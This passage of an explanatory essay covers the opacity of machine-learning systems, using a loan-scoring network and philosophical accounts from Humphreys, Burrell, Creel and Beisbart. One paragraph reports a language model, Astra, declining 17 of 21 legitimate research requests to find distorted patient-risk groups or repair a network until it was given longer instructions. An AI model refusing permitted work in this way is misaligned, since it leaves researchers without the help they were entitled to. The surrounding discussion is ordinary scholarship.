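# When a machine-learning system counts as known: criteria, audiences and limits

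## The question and the terms it needs

A machine-learning system is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data. Engineers choose its general form and a procedure for adjusting it, which then sets the details using a large stock of examples. Many of these systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called weights. A machine-learning system is opaque to a person or group to the degree that they find it hard to know and understand why it produces its outputs. People disagree about what must be true for a system to count as known by the company that trains it, an organisation that uses it or the people it affects.

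A developer with a model's file can print every weight and repeat every multiplication between input and output, but may still be unable to explain why the model produced that output. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, write that even the developers of networks trained on large datasets tend to lack a reliable way to see how an input leads to an output.

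The gap shows up even in small networks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained networks to play three simple grid games and gave the raw weights, about seventeen thousand numbers per network, to GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. One game was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player hits moles as they pop up from nine holes. Astra located all nine holes in every run but mostly missed how the game works. It described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player has to use a separate action to whack them. The study lasted three days and had only a handful of runs per game, so it settles little about larger systems, but it shows that a reader can have all of a network's weights and still not learn what they most want to know.

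### How a network gets its behaviour

Suppose a company, the developer, builds a network that scores loan applications. A bank, the deployer, buys the network and uses it. The network takes in twenty facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debts, missed payments and years in her current job, and estimates the chance that she will repay as a number between 0 and 1. The bank lends at 0.60 and above. One applicant scores 0.57, so the bank refuses her.

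Inside the network, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. With twenty inputs, one unit might compute

h = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b),

where the x's are the facts, the w's are the weights and b is one more adjustable number. The results feed a further layer of units, and so on to the final score. Training sets the weights, as follows.

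1. The developer starts with small random weights, so the first scores are worthless.
2. The program scores a batch of old applications whose outcomes the developer already has on record.
3. A formula turns the gap between scores and outcomes into a single number, the loss L.
4. Calculus gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: the new w is w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step.
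5. The program takes the next batch and repeats, often going through the whole stock of records several times.

The engineers write the layout, the loss formula and the procedure, but not rules such as "refuse people who have changed jobs twice". Any regularity in the records that lowers the loss can end up in the weights, including one that nobody wanted. Liu and Yang (2026) deliberately produced such a case in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained a small network to predict deaths among simulated hospital patients, using records that left out many deaths of women farmers over 65, as might happen where families take the dying home. The trained network's predicted odds of death for that group were about a fifth of those from a network trained on accurate records, although no line of code mentioned women farmers.

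Astra can also set a network's weights directly, without any training. Goworek and colleagues compared a network that Astra had written this way for the video game Breakout with a trained one. Only 815 of the written network's 20,486 weights differ from zero, while the trained network uses nearly all of its weights and most are tiny. Two language models, working separately and given the weights and the rules of the game, turned the written network back into short programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. A network can therefore be quite readable if somebody put a plan into it, but training puts in no plan of that kind.

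It is also hard to trace the weights back to the records. Søgaard (2024) notes in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that two copies of one network, trained on the same data in a different order, will be influenced by different data points. This leads Søgaard to define two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to an output, and training-opaque when they cannot say how the data produced the weights. The refused applicant could in principle get an answer of either type: "your missed payments lowered the score", or "past borrowers with files like yours often failed to repay".

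### Knowing facts, predicting, understanding and controlling

To say that someone "knows" the loan network can mean at least four things.

People may know facts about a neural network, such as how many weights it has, which records it was trained on, and how often it was right on a test. The weights themselves are also facts of this sort, but different lists of weights can produce the same behaviour. Reordering the units of a layer, along with their connections, changes the list but not the network's outputs. Ten units can be ordered in more than 3.5 million ways, and Søgaard uses a count of this kind to show how hard it can be to tell whether two networks compute the same thing.

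A loan officer who has seen ten thousand of the network's scores may be able to guess the next one closely without knowing what drives it. Similarly, the network may predict which borrowers will repay without capturing why they do. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, a model can predict well because it has found a real causal structure, because it has learned a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or because its training data contained an accidental pattern. The bank cannot tell which of these is true from high accuracy on past loans, and the difference matters once the economy changes.

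Understanding why requires more. A person must grasp the reasons for an outcome well enough to explain it and to say what would have happened had things differed. Someone who understands why the score was 0.57 could say, for instance, that eighteen months in the present job held it down and that three years would have brought it to 0.66. Philosophers disagree over how closely understanding is connected to explaining. Henk de Regt has defended the view that understanding a phenomenon is simply having an explanation of it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) instead defines understanding as having a mental model that follows the structure of a domain and so helps to predict and compress the data in it. On that account, a concise explanation is good evidence of understanding and a way to pass it on, but a person could understand something without having such an explanation.

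Control is different again, because the bank can move its cut-off, send every refusal to a loan officer or switch the network off without understanding a single score. Wood and Rebera describe a military case in which an opaque program flags an unarmed person as a threat and a human who reviews the footage catches the mistake. If the same program were put into a weapon that fires by itself, that check would be gone. The operators also could not easily set limits beforehand, since they may not know which mistakes to expect. Control without understanding works mainly by catching bad outputs after they appear. Changing the network itself, or predicting what it will do with applicants unlike any so far, requires some account of how it works. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) ties the value of such accounts to these uses.

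The developer, the bank and the applicant want different items from this list. The developer's engineers ask what in the network or its training data produced the 0.57, because they may have to fix it. The bank asks whether scores near the cut-off will keep separating those who repay from those who do not, and whether it can defend a refusal if a regulator asks. The applicant asks what in her file counted against her, whether it was accurate and what she could change. A full answer to the engineers could be useless to her, and an average accuracy that satisfies the bank gives her no information about her own case.

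Her question also contains an unstated comparison. She may be comparing herself with an average applicant, a neighbour who got a loan, or herself a year ago. Liu and Yang met the same problem when they asked Astra to find patient groups whose predicted risk was distorted, or to repair the network. Given a one-sentence instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 such tasks, often on the ground that no risk counts as distorted until someone chooses a reference. Liu and Yang accept the mathematics but say they had asked a different question. The refusals stopped when a longer instruction told the model to choose a sensible reference and name it.

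### Three sources of opacity, and their remedies

Much of the later discussion starts from Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, which distinguishes three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque. The distinction matters because a remedy for one can fail to address the others.

The simplest obstacle is secrecy, where a company or state deliberately withholds how a system works, as when the developer's contract forbids the bank to inspect the network. The remedy is disclosure or, if there is a fair reason for confidentiality, inspection by an auditor bound to secrecy.

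Even if the developer published the code and the weights, the applicant could not use them, because she lacks the specialist technical skill to read them. She needs either education or, more realistically, a competent person to act for her.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and the scale and style of human reasoning. Neither publication nor a degree in computer science removes it, since the developer's best engineer faces the same difficulty. The remedy has to be technical, either methods that make the network's working intelligible or a simpler model in its place. Søgaard tries to identify the cause by taking a model that everyone finds clear and adding one suspect property at a time. A decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, is clear when it is small. With millions of questions, nobody can grasp it, although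 each question is as plain as before. Size alone is therefore enough to cause inference-opacity, while non-linear or continuous arithmetic is not, because small models with those features remain easy to follow.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) assigns the remedies differently. It proposes that systems with built-in explanations could address both the lack of skill and the mismatch, while overcoming secrecy may be hard and is sometimes undesirable. That seems half right. Both problems call for a kind of translation, but the applicant needs a plain explanation, while the engineer needs assurance that the explanation matches what the network computes. A system could easily provide the first without the second. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) keeps Burrell's principle and extends her list for questions of governance, adding the opacity that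 arises when standards bodies translate norms into technical rules, when the governed system behaves strategically, and when a regulated company in effect oversees itself.

### Transparent to whom

Two of Burrell's three sources of opacity already refer to the person trying to understand the system. For the third, this raises the question of whether opacity is a property of the system or of that person's situation. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, argues that much of the disagreement in the literature comes from leaving this question unsettled. He favours the second answer because people differ in what they already know and what they need to find out, and therefore in which elements of a process are relevant to them. Whole populations of knowers also differ in the amount, kind and complexity of information they can process.

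During the French Revolution, a large team of human calculators produced mathematical tables for the new decimal system, each doing a small step without needing to understand the rest. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a philosopher's blog post, describes how the process could be opaque to each calculator but clear to the mathematician who supervised all of it.

Liu and Yang come close to testing this experimentally. In networks of 3,457 weights, they planted a relationship in which risk rose only when two laboratory values were both high. Given only the printed weights and the short instruction, Astra recovered the relationship in one run out of three. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all three, even when the tool gave only the network's predictions and not its weights. The network stayed the same while Astra's means of examining it changed.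 These were small networks and simulated patients, so a calculation tool might not do the same for a system with billions of weights. But size makes a network opaque only to readers who lack the memory, time or tools to deal with it, which supports Greif.

Some opacity may be permanent for a given kind of knower because of that knower's own nature, for example human limits of time and memory. This is usually called essential opacity. "Essential" here means that these knowers have no realistic way past their limits, though other knowers might, so Greif warns against reading it as a fact about the machine alone.

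Greif adds that someone can know how a model operates without knowing what it represents, and that more time and memory would not remove this difficulty. He compares the elements of a computer model to letters of the alphabet, which, unlike some brushstrokes in a painting, stand for nothing until they form part of a word. The comparison rests on the fact that the same basic operations can serve to model almost anything. An engineer might follow every operation in the loan network and still not know whether some internal quantity tracks unstable work or a poor neighbourhood. To find out, she has to study the applicants and their lives as well as the arithmetic.

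Transparency is the absence of opacity for a stated audience. The claim that a loan network is transparent is incomplete until it names that audience, such as the developer's engineers or the applicants who are refused loans. Publishing information can help make a system transparent but does not guarantee it.

### The documents at issue

Developers make most of their disclosures in a few kinds of document. A model card, a format introduced in 2018, is a short text that accompanies a model and explains its purpose and responsible use. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and it often covers the product around the model as well. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the system card to Meta, whose researchers argued that risk arises where data, model and product meet. Typical contents are the intended use, details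 of the model and its data, test results, and known limitations and biases.

The label covers documents for different readers. In the survey by Sidhpurwala and colleagues, OpenAI's cards report safety tests and evaluations by outside groups, and Anthropic's contain long sections on attempts to make the model misbehave. Meta's 22 cards mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Google relies on model cards, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve a similar purpose. The documents have no common structure, which makes the companies' products hard to compare.

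Instructions for use are a third kind, which the supplier gives to the deployer. The European Union's AI Act requires them for high-risk systems, and they cover such things as the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the arrangements for human oversight. In the loan example, the bank would receive these instructions and its technical staff might read the model card. The applicant would probably see only a letter of refusal.

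### Six views

Six answers to the question of when a system counts as known are in play.

1. Someone must be able to check every relevant step between input and output, a demand with roots in Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity as not knowing all the relevant elements of a process.
2. Someone must understand why the outputs arise, well enough to explain them and to say what would have changed them.
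3. Researchers must identify the mechanism that training has produced inside the network and show that its parts cause the outputs.
4. Tested reliability is enough, and a good record under suitable tests justifies relying on a system whose inside remains obscure.
5. The public must be able to judge what developers disclose, so publication counts only when it reaches people who can process and use it.
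6. Disclosure, however full, cannot yield knowledge of a working system, because a look inside does not show how the system behaves among the people and institutions that use it.

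## First view: every relevant step must be checkable

Most of this debate starts from definitions that Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, wrote with computer simulations in mind. In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, he called the relation between a simulation's start and its end opaque because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of the steps in between. Humphreys (2009) generalized the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

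A new engineer at the loan network's developer may find its code opaque on Monday and have mastered it by Friday, but essential opacity does not go away with time. Humphreys calls it a fantasy that people could "in principle" work through a simulation by hand, since nobody will ever have the memory and speed to do it.

Humphreys did not infer that scientists should distrust simulations. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* quotes his advice to stop insisting on transparency in computational science. Anyone who makes checkability a condition of knowing a system is therefore stricter than Humphreys was.

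### The model of a surveyable proof

The ideal behind the definition is a mathematical proof that a reader can go through line by line. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, and he argued that Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem was not surveyable. The theorem states that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring countries must differ. If it were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five. Appel and Haken listed configurations of countries, at least one of which such a map would have to contain, and then used a computer to show that none of these configurations, more than a thousand in all, can occur in it. They admit that the computations make the proof longer than mathematicians had traditionally accepted.

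Tymoczko held that the proof had a gap and that the results of a well-designed experiment filled it. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Appel and Haken did survey every configuration and merely used a computer to do so, as Beisbart (2021) reports in *Opacity thought through*. Tymoczko and Teller disagree about whether people who check something with a tool have checked it themselves. Teller has a point, because nobody can hold a fifty-page proof in mind at once and mathematicians already rely on paper. But paper stores steps that a person has gone through, whereas nobody went through the steps the computer carried out. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how the dispute came to involve Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

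Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, extend surveyability from proofs to computations. They treat a computation as an argument that justifies its output. The computation is opaque to someone who does not have access to, and cannot survey, all the steps of that justification. A person may lack access because the machine generates and discards steps too fast, or because their memory is too small. Even someone with a full record of the steps may be unable to survey them, because surveying requires checking that each step is valid.

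Prior knowledge reduces the number of steps a person has to check. Durán and Formanek describe someone who writes a program in machine code that prints "hello world". If she knows how the processor's circuits add two digits, she may treat each addition as a single justified step, and so can justify the whole run. Durán and Formanek call a justification surveyable if it is finite and someone can check it in finite time, but they let the amount of time depend on the agent. They have to, because every program that stops has finitely many steps, so finiteness alone would not rule any of them out.

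Julian Newman, whom they criticise, thinks opacity in simulations is a symptom of poor engineering, since people can follow well-designed software module by module. They answer that good engineering also creates opacity, because a module hides its details from the programmers who use it. Newman's remedy would not help much with a trained network, since no engineer divided its weights into modules with separate functions.

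### How long the checking takes

In a 2016 paper that Creel discusses, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person with the input and the model's parameters can, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed for a prediction. He calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

In a version of the loan network with a single layer of ten units, each unit needs twenty multiplications, twenty additions and one look-up of the tanh curve, which makes 410 operations for the layer. Combining the ten results into a score takes 21 more. At one operation a second, a clerk with a table of values for the curves could compute the applicant's score of 0.57 in just over seven minutes.

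Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense model uses every weight to produce each token, usually in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion operations per token. A year has about 31.6 million seconds. The table shows how long one person would take to check the operations at one per second without stopping.

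| Computation | Operations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One loan score, ten units | 431 | 7 minutes |
| One risk score from Liu and Yang's networks of 3,457 weights | about 7,000 | 2 hours |
| One token from a model with 7 billion weights | about 14 billion | 440 years |
| An answer of 500 tokens from the same model | about 7 trillion | 220,000 years |

These times are underestimates, since hardly anyone can multiply two long decimals in a second. At that speed, a million people sharing the work would finish one token in about four hours and the whole answer in 81 days, but none of them would know all the steps. Humphreys notes the parallel with large scientific collaborations, in which no one person understands everything, but thinks opacity in computing has very different sources.

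The seven-minute case is a bigger problem for this view than the 440-year case. The loan network is simulatable, but a clerk who has worked out the score by hand still cannot tell the applicant why she got it. The network is not decomposable, because although income has an intuitive meaning, a weighted sum of income, missed payments and eighteen other facts usually does not.

### Which steps are relevant

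Beisbart doubts that Humphreys's definition is clear, because Humphreys says only that what counts as a relevant element depends on the kind of process. A climate simulation can be described coarsely as one long calculation that solves some equations. It can also be divided into one calculation for each moment of simulated time, or more finely into a huge number of additions and multiplications. If the elements are coarse, they plainly matter, but there are few of them and scientists can know their results, so the simulation is not opaque. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters, so it does not follow that the simulation is opaque.

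Beisbart rejects the idea that relevance depends on what the investigator wants to find out, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about its details.

Language models fit the dilemma well. An engineer can print the output of each of a model's dozens of layers, but a finer description of the model includes billions of operations per token. Engineers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory. This changes nearly every operation, frequently with little effect on the answers, so most of the operations can hardly matter individually.

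Beisbart accepts that Durán and Formanek avoid the dilemma. Nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however one divides it up. But he thinks they have only restated the familiar problem of verification, which is to show that a program solves its equations correctly. Engineers verify simulations without checking them by hand, typically by testing the program on problems whose solutions they already know.

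Beisbart also imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. At one step a variable v rises above 1 because, one step earlier, v was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. Susan knows all these values, but she may not have grasped that the earlier ones are the reason for the later one. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. So checking every step does not remove opacity as Beisbart understands it, which includes difficulty in understanding why an outcome arose.

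We also learn less from checking a trained network's steps than from checking a climate program's. A climate program's equations come largely from physics, so someone who checks that the program solves them learns what those equations imply. The loan network's weights come from fitting old records, so someone who checks all 431 operations learns only that the network gives this applicant 0.57. The check gives no reason to believe that 57 in every 100 such applicants would repay.

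### One input and the whole system

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology* quotes a passage from Humphreys's 2004 book that traces all opacity in this area to the need for computational speed. Humphreys suggested that a process would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Creel answers that the problem is size, not speed, since anyone can read a fast program's log after it has finished, but reading the whole log could take longer than a lifetime.

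She also objects that tracing one input to its output does not make the whole model transparent, because the program might immediately print an error message for that input. This objection applies to Lipton as well.

In a balanced decision tree with about a million questions, each decision takes only twenty. A clerk can therefore follow any single case in a minute or two and still not know how the tree treats applicants in general. Creel does not think tracing every path would solve this either, because there can be infinitely many inputs, and predicting what a program will do with a new one requires knowing how its parts work together.

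If people can know more or less of a system in this way, opacity seems to come in degrees. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that it does, although Humphreys's definitions read as if a process is either opaque or not. Two people can know different amounts about the same process, and one person's knowledge of it can change over time. Where opacity is essential, the agent's nature limits how far she can reduce it.

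San Pedro's example is the simulation of a pendulum of length L. Its angle θ obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Standard textbook methods do not solve this equation, so a computer approximates the motion numerically. For small swings, however, sin θ is nearly equal to θ. An expert who makes that substitution gets

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t),

which a student can check in a few lines. An opaque process has given way to a transparent one. The price is a narrower scope, since the substitution is off by half a per cent at 10 degrees and by about a fifth at 60. San Pedro also considers the possibility that expert knowledge is itself opaque, in which case the opacity has merely moved from the computer to the expert. Still, people can sometimes get a checkable answer by asking a more limited question, and that is encouraging for anyone who holds this view.

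San Pedro ties opacity closely to agents. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, holds that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the person facing it, so greater skill would not remove it. This conflicts with Humphreys's definition of opacity as an agent's lack of knowledge. Alvarado needs either a different definition or an obstacle that would stop every agent, however capable.

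The way networks represent the world may be an obstacle to checking every step. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes how Humphreys later extended his idea to deep networks. These networks spread each feature over many units, use each unit for many features, and may respond to aspects of the world for which people have no concepts. More time for arithmetic would not supply those concepts, but scientists do invent new ones, so this opacity may depend on the agent after all. Ratti objects that it hinders only some aims. Cancer researchers cannot turn a very large model into an account of the disease's mechanism, but they can still compare its tumour classifications with clinical and laboratory measurements.

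### What Rice's theorem rules out

Another obstacle that may stop everyone comes from the theory of computation. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose an algorithm D could tell whether any given program ever approves a loan. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M and then, if M stops, approves every applicant. The new program approves a loan if and only if M stops, so we could use D to decide whether any given program stops, which Turing showed no algorithm can do in every case.

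Creel mentions the halting problem, the subject of Turing's result, as a sign that people may be unable to predict some programs at all. The loan network differs from such programs because it is fixed and finite, and always stops after the same number of operations. Rice's theorem also concerns a single method for all programs, and the loan network is only one program. If each fact about an applicant can take only a limited number of values, someone could in principle score every possible applicant and so answer any question about the network's behaviour.

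In practice, nobody could score every possible applicant. If each of the twenty facts can take 100 values, there are 10⁴⁰ possible applicants, and a machine that scored a billion billion of them every second would need about 300 trillion years. This limit comes from computing time, not from Rice's theorem.

A better method can avoid the limit. Suppose that the ten weights on income and the ten weights that combine the units into a score are all positive. Since the curves in the network only rise, a higher income can never lower the score. A person can confirm this by checking the signs of twenty weights, and it holds for all 10⁴⁰ applicants. Training does not usually produce such weights, but Rice's theorem rules out only a universal certifier, not proofs about particular networks. The theorem matters more when a language model writes and runs its own programs, because the checker cannot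 know in advance what sort of program will come. Even then, the checker can set a time limit or accept only programs that arrive with a proof.

### Letting a machine check

A defender of this view might hope to avoid the 440 years by having a machine do the checking. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed something similar for the four-colour theorem in a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986). He wrote that a more convincing proof needed more use of the computer, not less. He wanted a single run of a program, along with a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs "yes". A proof-checking program could then check that proof. Mathematicians have since written out the whole proof in Coq, a formal system whose software checks every inference.

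Lean is a newer system of the same type. Its central program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

A mathematician who runs the checker on a Lean proof can know that the theorem follows from the axioms without reading the proof. She still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, because they may not express what the author claims in English, and she has to see which axioms the proof uses. She also relies on the kernel and her computer. This is far less to survey than a long proof, and it seems enough for knowledge. If so, people can know that a conclusion is true without surveying every step. Teller would presumably say that she has surveyed the steps with a tool, but then surveying no longer requires a person to go through them.

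She can be certain that the theorem is true and still not see why. If a language model wrote the proof, she also learns nothing about how the model found it, because the kernel checks only the proof.

A prediction that a borrower will repay can't be checked like a theorem, because nobody can derive it from axioms. A machine could repeat the network's arithmetic, but that would only confirm that the score is 0.57. Formal proof can establish properties such as the one about income, but only if someone first states exactly which property the network should have.

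### Finding the fault

The view is right that when something goes wrong, people need to be able to inspect any part they suspect. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same model in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. The results differed, and comparing them uncovered coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. The scientists then had to examine numerical details, such as the accuracy of the integration, before the packages agreed. They needed this access even though they did not have to check every operation.

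Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, fears that organisations are losing this ability as they adopt language models. He counts a process as opaque if the responsible person cannot survey its steps in time to act. Neither users nor engineers can survey a language model's steps while it is working, and he doubts that they always could afterwards. Air-crash investigators use the flight recorder and the wreckage to trace the cause. Schliesser knows of no such recorder for language models, and expects people to learn less from failures in processes that use them.

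Part of this problem is ordinary record-keeping. A developer who has stored the weights, the exact input and any random choices can usually repeat a computation and look up any number in it, though interpreting the numbers is harder. A bank that wants to re-examine the applicant's 0.57 a year later needs the version of the network that produced it, her file as it stood at the time, and someone allowed to open both. Otherwise the bank may be unable to tell a wrong entry in her file from a fault in the network.

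## Second view: someone must understand why the outputs arise

A clerk who calculates the applicant's 0.57 by hand has checked every step but still cannot tell her why she got it. On the second view, the clerk therefore does not yet know the network. Beisbart builds this idea into his definition of opacity. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Opacity is therefore a matter of degree, and Beisbart leaves the threshold for calling a method simply "opaque" to the context.

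A person can know why something happens without understanding why. Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* describes a man who has often heard on the news that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth. He knows why it is warming but does not understand why, because he cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883.

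### What a person who understands can do

Beisbart takes his marks of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Let p be an outcome and q its explanation. In the loan case, p is the score of 0.57, and q might be that eighteen months in her present job and two missed payments held it down. Hills holds that someone who understands why p can do six things:

1. follow an explanation of p that somebody else gives;
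2. explain p in their own words;
3. conclude from q that p is true, or probably true;
4. conclude from a slightly different q* that a slightly different p* would be true;
5. give the right explanation, q, when told that p;
6. give the right explanation, q*, when told that p*.

A loan officer who had memorised a memo from the developer could repeat q, rephrase it and connect it with the score of 0.57. The abilities that involve p* and q* are much harder to fake, because the officer must say what the applicant would have scored if she had been in the job for three years, or what in her file would have had to differ for her to score 0.60.

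Beisbart uses a British climate model, HadCM3, to show how demanding this is. Gregory and Lowe reported in 2000 that the model predicted sea level would rise 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know why the model gave this figure, because they know its starting conditions and equations and have tested whether the program solves the equations well enough. But they cannot work out in their heads how the figure would change if the model represented clouds differently, or what change would lower it to 0.32 metres.

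They could change the program and run it again. Beisbart replies that this takes so much computing time that the inference remains difficult. In a test he cites, simulating one month with a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours of processor time. At that rate, 400 simulated years would take more than two years.

This reply does not carry over to the loan network, because the bank can get any single what-if answer in a fraction of a second by scoring an altered file. But the bank lacks the kind of explanation the climate scientists start with, in terms of air, oceans and known equations, because nobody knows what most of the network's internal quantities stand for. What-if answers take far more computation for the climate model, but knowing why its outputs arise is fairly easy.

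Páez doubts that such easily obtained answers amount to understanding. He argues that someone who changes the inputs and watches the outputs can only generalise from a limited number of trials, whereas genuine counterfactual reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. That seems too strict. Páez also writes that adjusting a lever and watching the effects is a way to begin to understand a system, and people have learned a lot about engines and medicines this way. Still, a long table of altered files and their scores would not give the loan officer the abilities on Hills's list. The officer needs something short enough to remember that also covers files nobody has tried.

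### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Computer scientists use "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" in several conflicting ways. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, proposes to define all three by what stakeholders can understand, where the stakeholders are the people who build a system, use it or are affected by it. A model is transparent to a stakeholder, or equivalently interpretable, if she can understand it to a sufficient degree. It is explainable to her if it comes with a method whose output puts her in a position to understand why it made its decision. She understands the decision if she accepts an explanation of it and can use what the explanation tells her about causes and effects, but merely feeling that everything makes sense does not count as understanding.

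This view explains why Burrell's three sources of opacity belong together, because secrecy, lack of skill and complexity all stop somebody from understanding. It departs from a common usage in which a system is transparent if its code is public, since a stakeholder might understand a system without seeing its code. The refused applicant may be satisfied with that understanding, but an auditor who has to check whether the explanation is true still needs the code.

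Páez distinguishes understanding why something happened from objectual understanding, which is a grasp of how the parts of a system depend on one another. He argues that understanding why is a local case of objectual understanding, because nobody can answer what-if questions about one decision without some grasp of the system that made it. He thinks people can best get this grasp of an opaque network from an approximate model.

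An approximate model is partly false, as a subway map is. The map distorts distances and misplaces tunnels to help passengers find their way, but it must still show the right lines, stations and interchanges. Páez judges an approximate model by how well it fits the network it approximates, whether its users know where it fails, and whether they can understand it. He adds that users differ in how much time they have. In a 2018 survey of such methods, he found none whose inventors had run real experiments on how long people need to understand the result.

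### Which algorithm, which code, which run

"Understanding the system" can also refer to different parts of the system. Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency.

Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. People often lack it in genetic programming, where a computer breeds programs by swapping and mutating pieces of the most successful ones. The resulting program may be so long and strange that nobody can say what its algorithm is. Human-written programs can have the same problem. To keep a large model running, climate modellers add "kludges", local fixes with no theoretical motivation, which may change the whole model's algorithm.

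Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. A scientist may know that her program integrates a function but not how, because she calls a ready-made Python routine. If the routine treats her data in a way she doesn't expect, it can return a wrong number without an error message.

Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, and nobody could discover this by reading the program. The code of a program that predicts reoffending also would not show that its data came from a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race.

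Each form can occur without the others. The scientist who relies on the Python routine has functional but not structural transparency, and a programmer who knows both the algorithm and the code may not know about the flipped bits. Creel's example of run transparency comes from Google, where researchers used an image-recognition network to generate pictures of the features it used to recognize dumbbells. The pictures also showed arms, so the researchers suspected that the training images had never included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They had learned something about the training data, though they could not trace the mistake to particular units or state the rule the network had learned.

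Engineers know the algorithm that trains a neural network but generally not the decision procedure that training produces, so the network lacks functional transparency in that respect. Creel grants that someone can trace an input through every unit of a small network, as the clerk did, and in that sense see how the code works. But the trace does not reveal the rules by which the network sorts cases.

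Creel's division is most useful for deciding what to look for. A bank that suspects a corrupted file needs run transparency, while a regulator who suspects an unwritten rule against part-time workers needs functional transparency, at least for the part of the procedure that affects those workers.

### How the question changes with the person

Creel adapted her levels from David Marr's work on vision. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Carlos Zednik also uses Marr's levels, but he matches them to the questions people in different roles are likely to ask. Someone affected by a decision may want to know what the system does and why, while a developer repairing the system also needs to know how it works and where to intervene.

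Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, think that Creel's forms reflect the concerns of computer scientists too closely. Like Greif, they hold that a system's opacity depends on who deals with it and what they want from it. Most computer scientists regard explicit rules as clearer than a deep neural network. Researchers who model human vision take the opposite view because a network, unlike explicit rules, can show how something built a little like the brain might produce what people see. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree and a neural network equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism.

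They replace Creel's levels with three kinds of opacity:

- Access opacity means that people cannot find out how the system is built and how it works. It can affect the training data, the training procedure and the trained model separately.
- Link opacity means that a model tells scientists too little about the causes, mechanisms or laws of the thing it models.
- Semantic opacity means that people cannot give a meaning to the information a model stores or to the steps by which it uses that information.

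In the loan case, the bank has an access problem if the developer keeps the training records secret. It has a semantic problem if it has the records and the weights but cannot tell what a given unit tracks. It has a link problem if it knows exactly how the network uses missed payments but not why people who miss payments later default.

The term "link opacity" stretches the meaning of "opacity". The biologist can understand the decision tree fully but does not understand the disease. If a model counts as opaque whenever it does not answer its user's question, then a railway timetable is opaque to someone who wants to know why trains run late. It seems better to distinguish the claim that people do not understand the model from the claim that the model does not help them understand something else.

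### Fitting a simple rule to one decision

In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME, a program that can address the refused applicant's questions and works with almost any classifier. It produces a surrogate explanation, a simpler model fitted to a complex model's behaviour to explain it. Suppose the bank uses LIME on the applicant's file. She earns $40,000, owes $12,000, has missed two payments and has been in her job for eighteen months. The procedure runs roughly as follows, with invented numbers.

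1. LIME makes 5,000 altered copies of her file, with a little more income here or an extra missed payment there.
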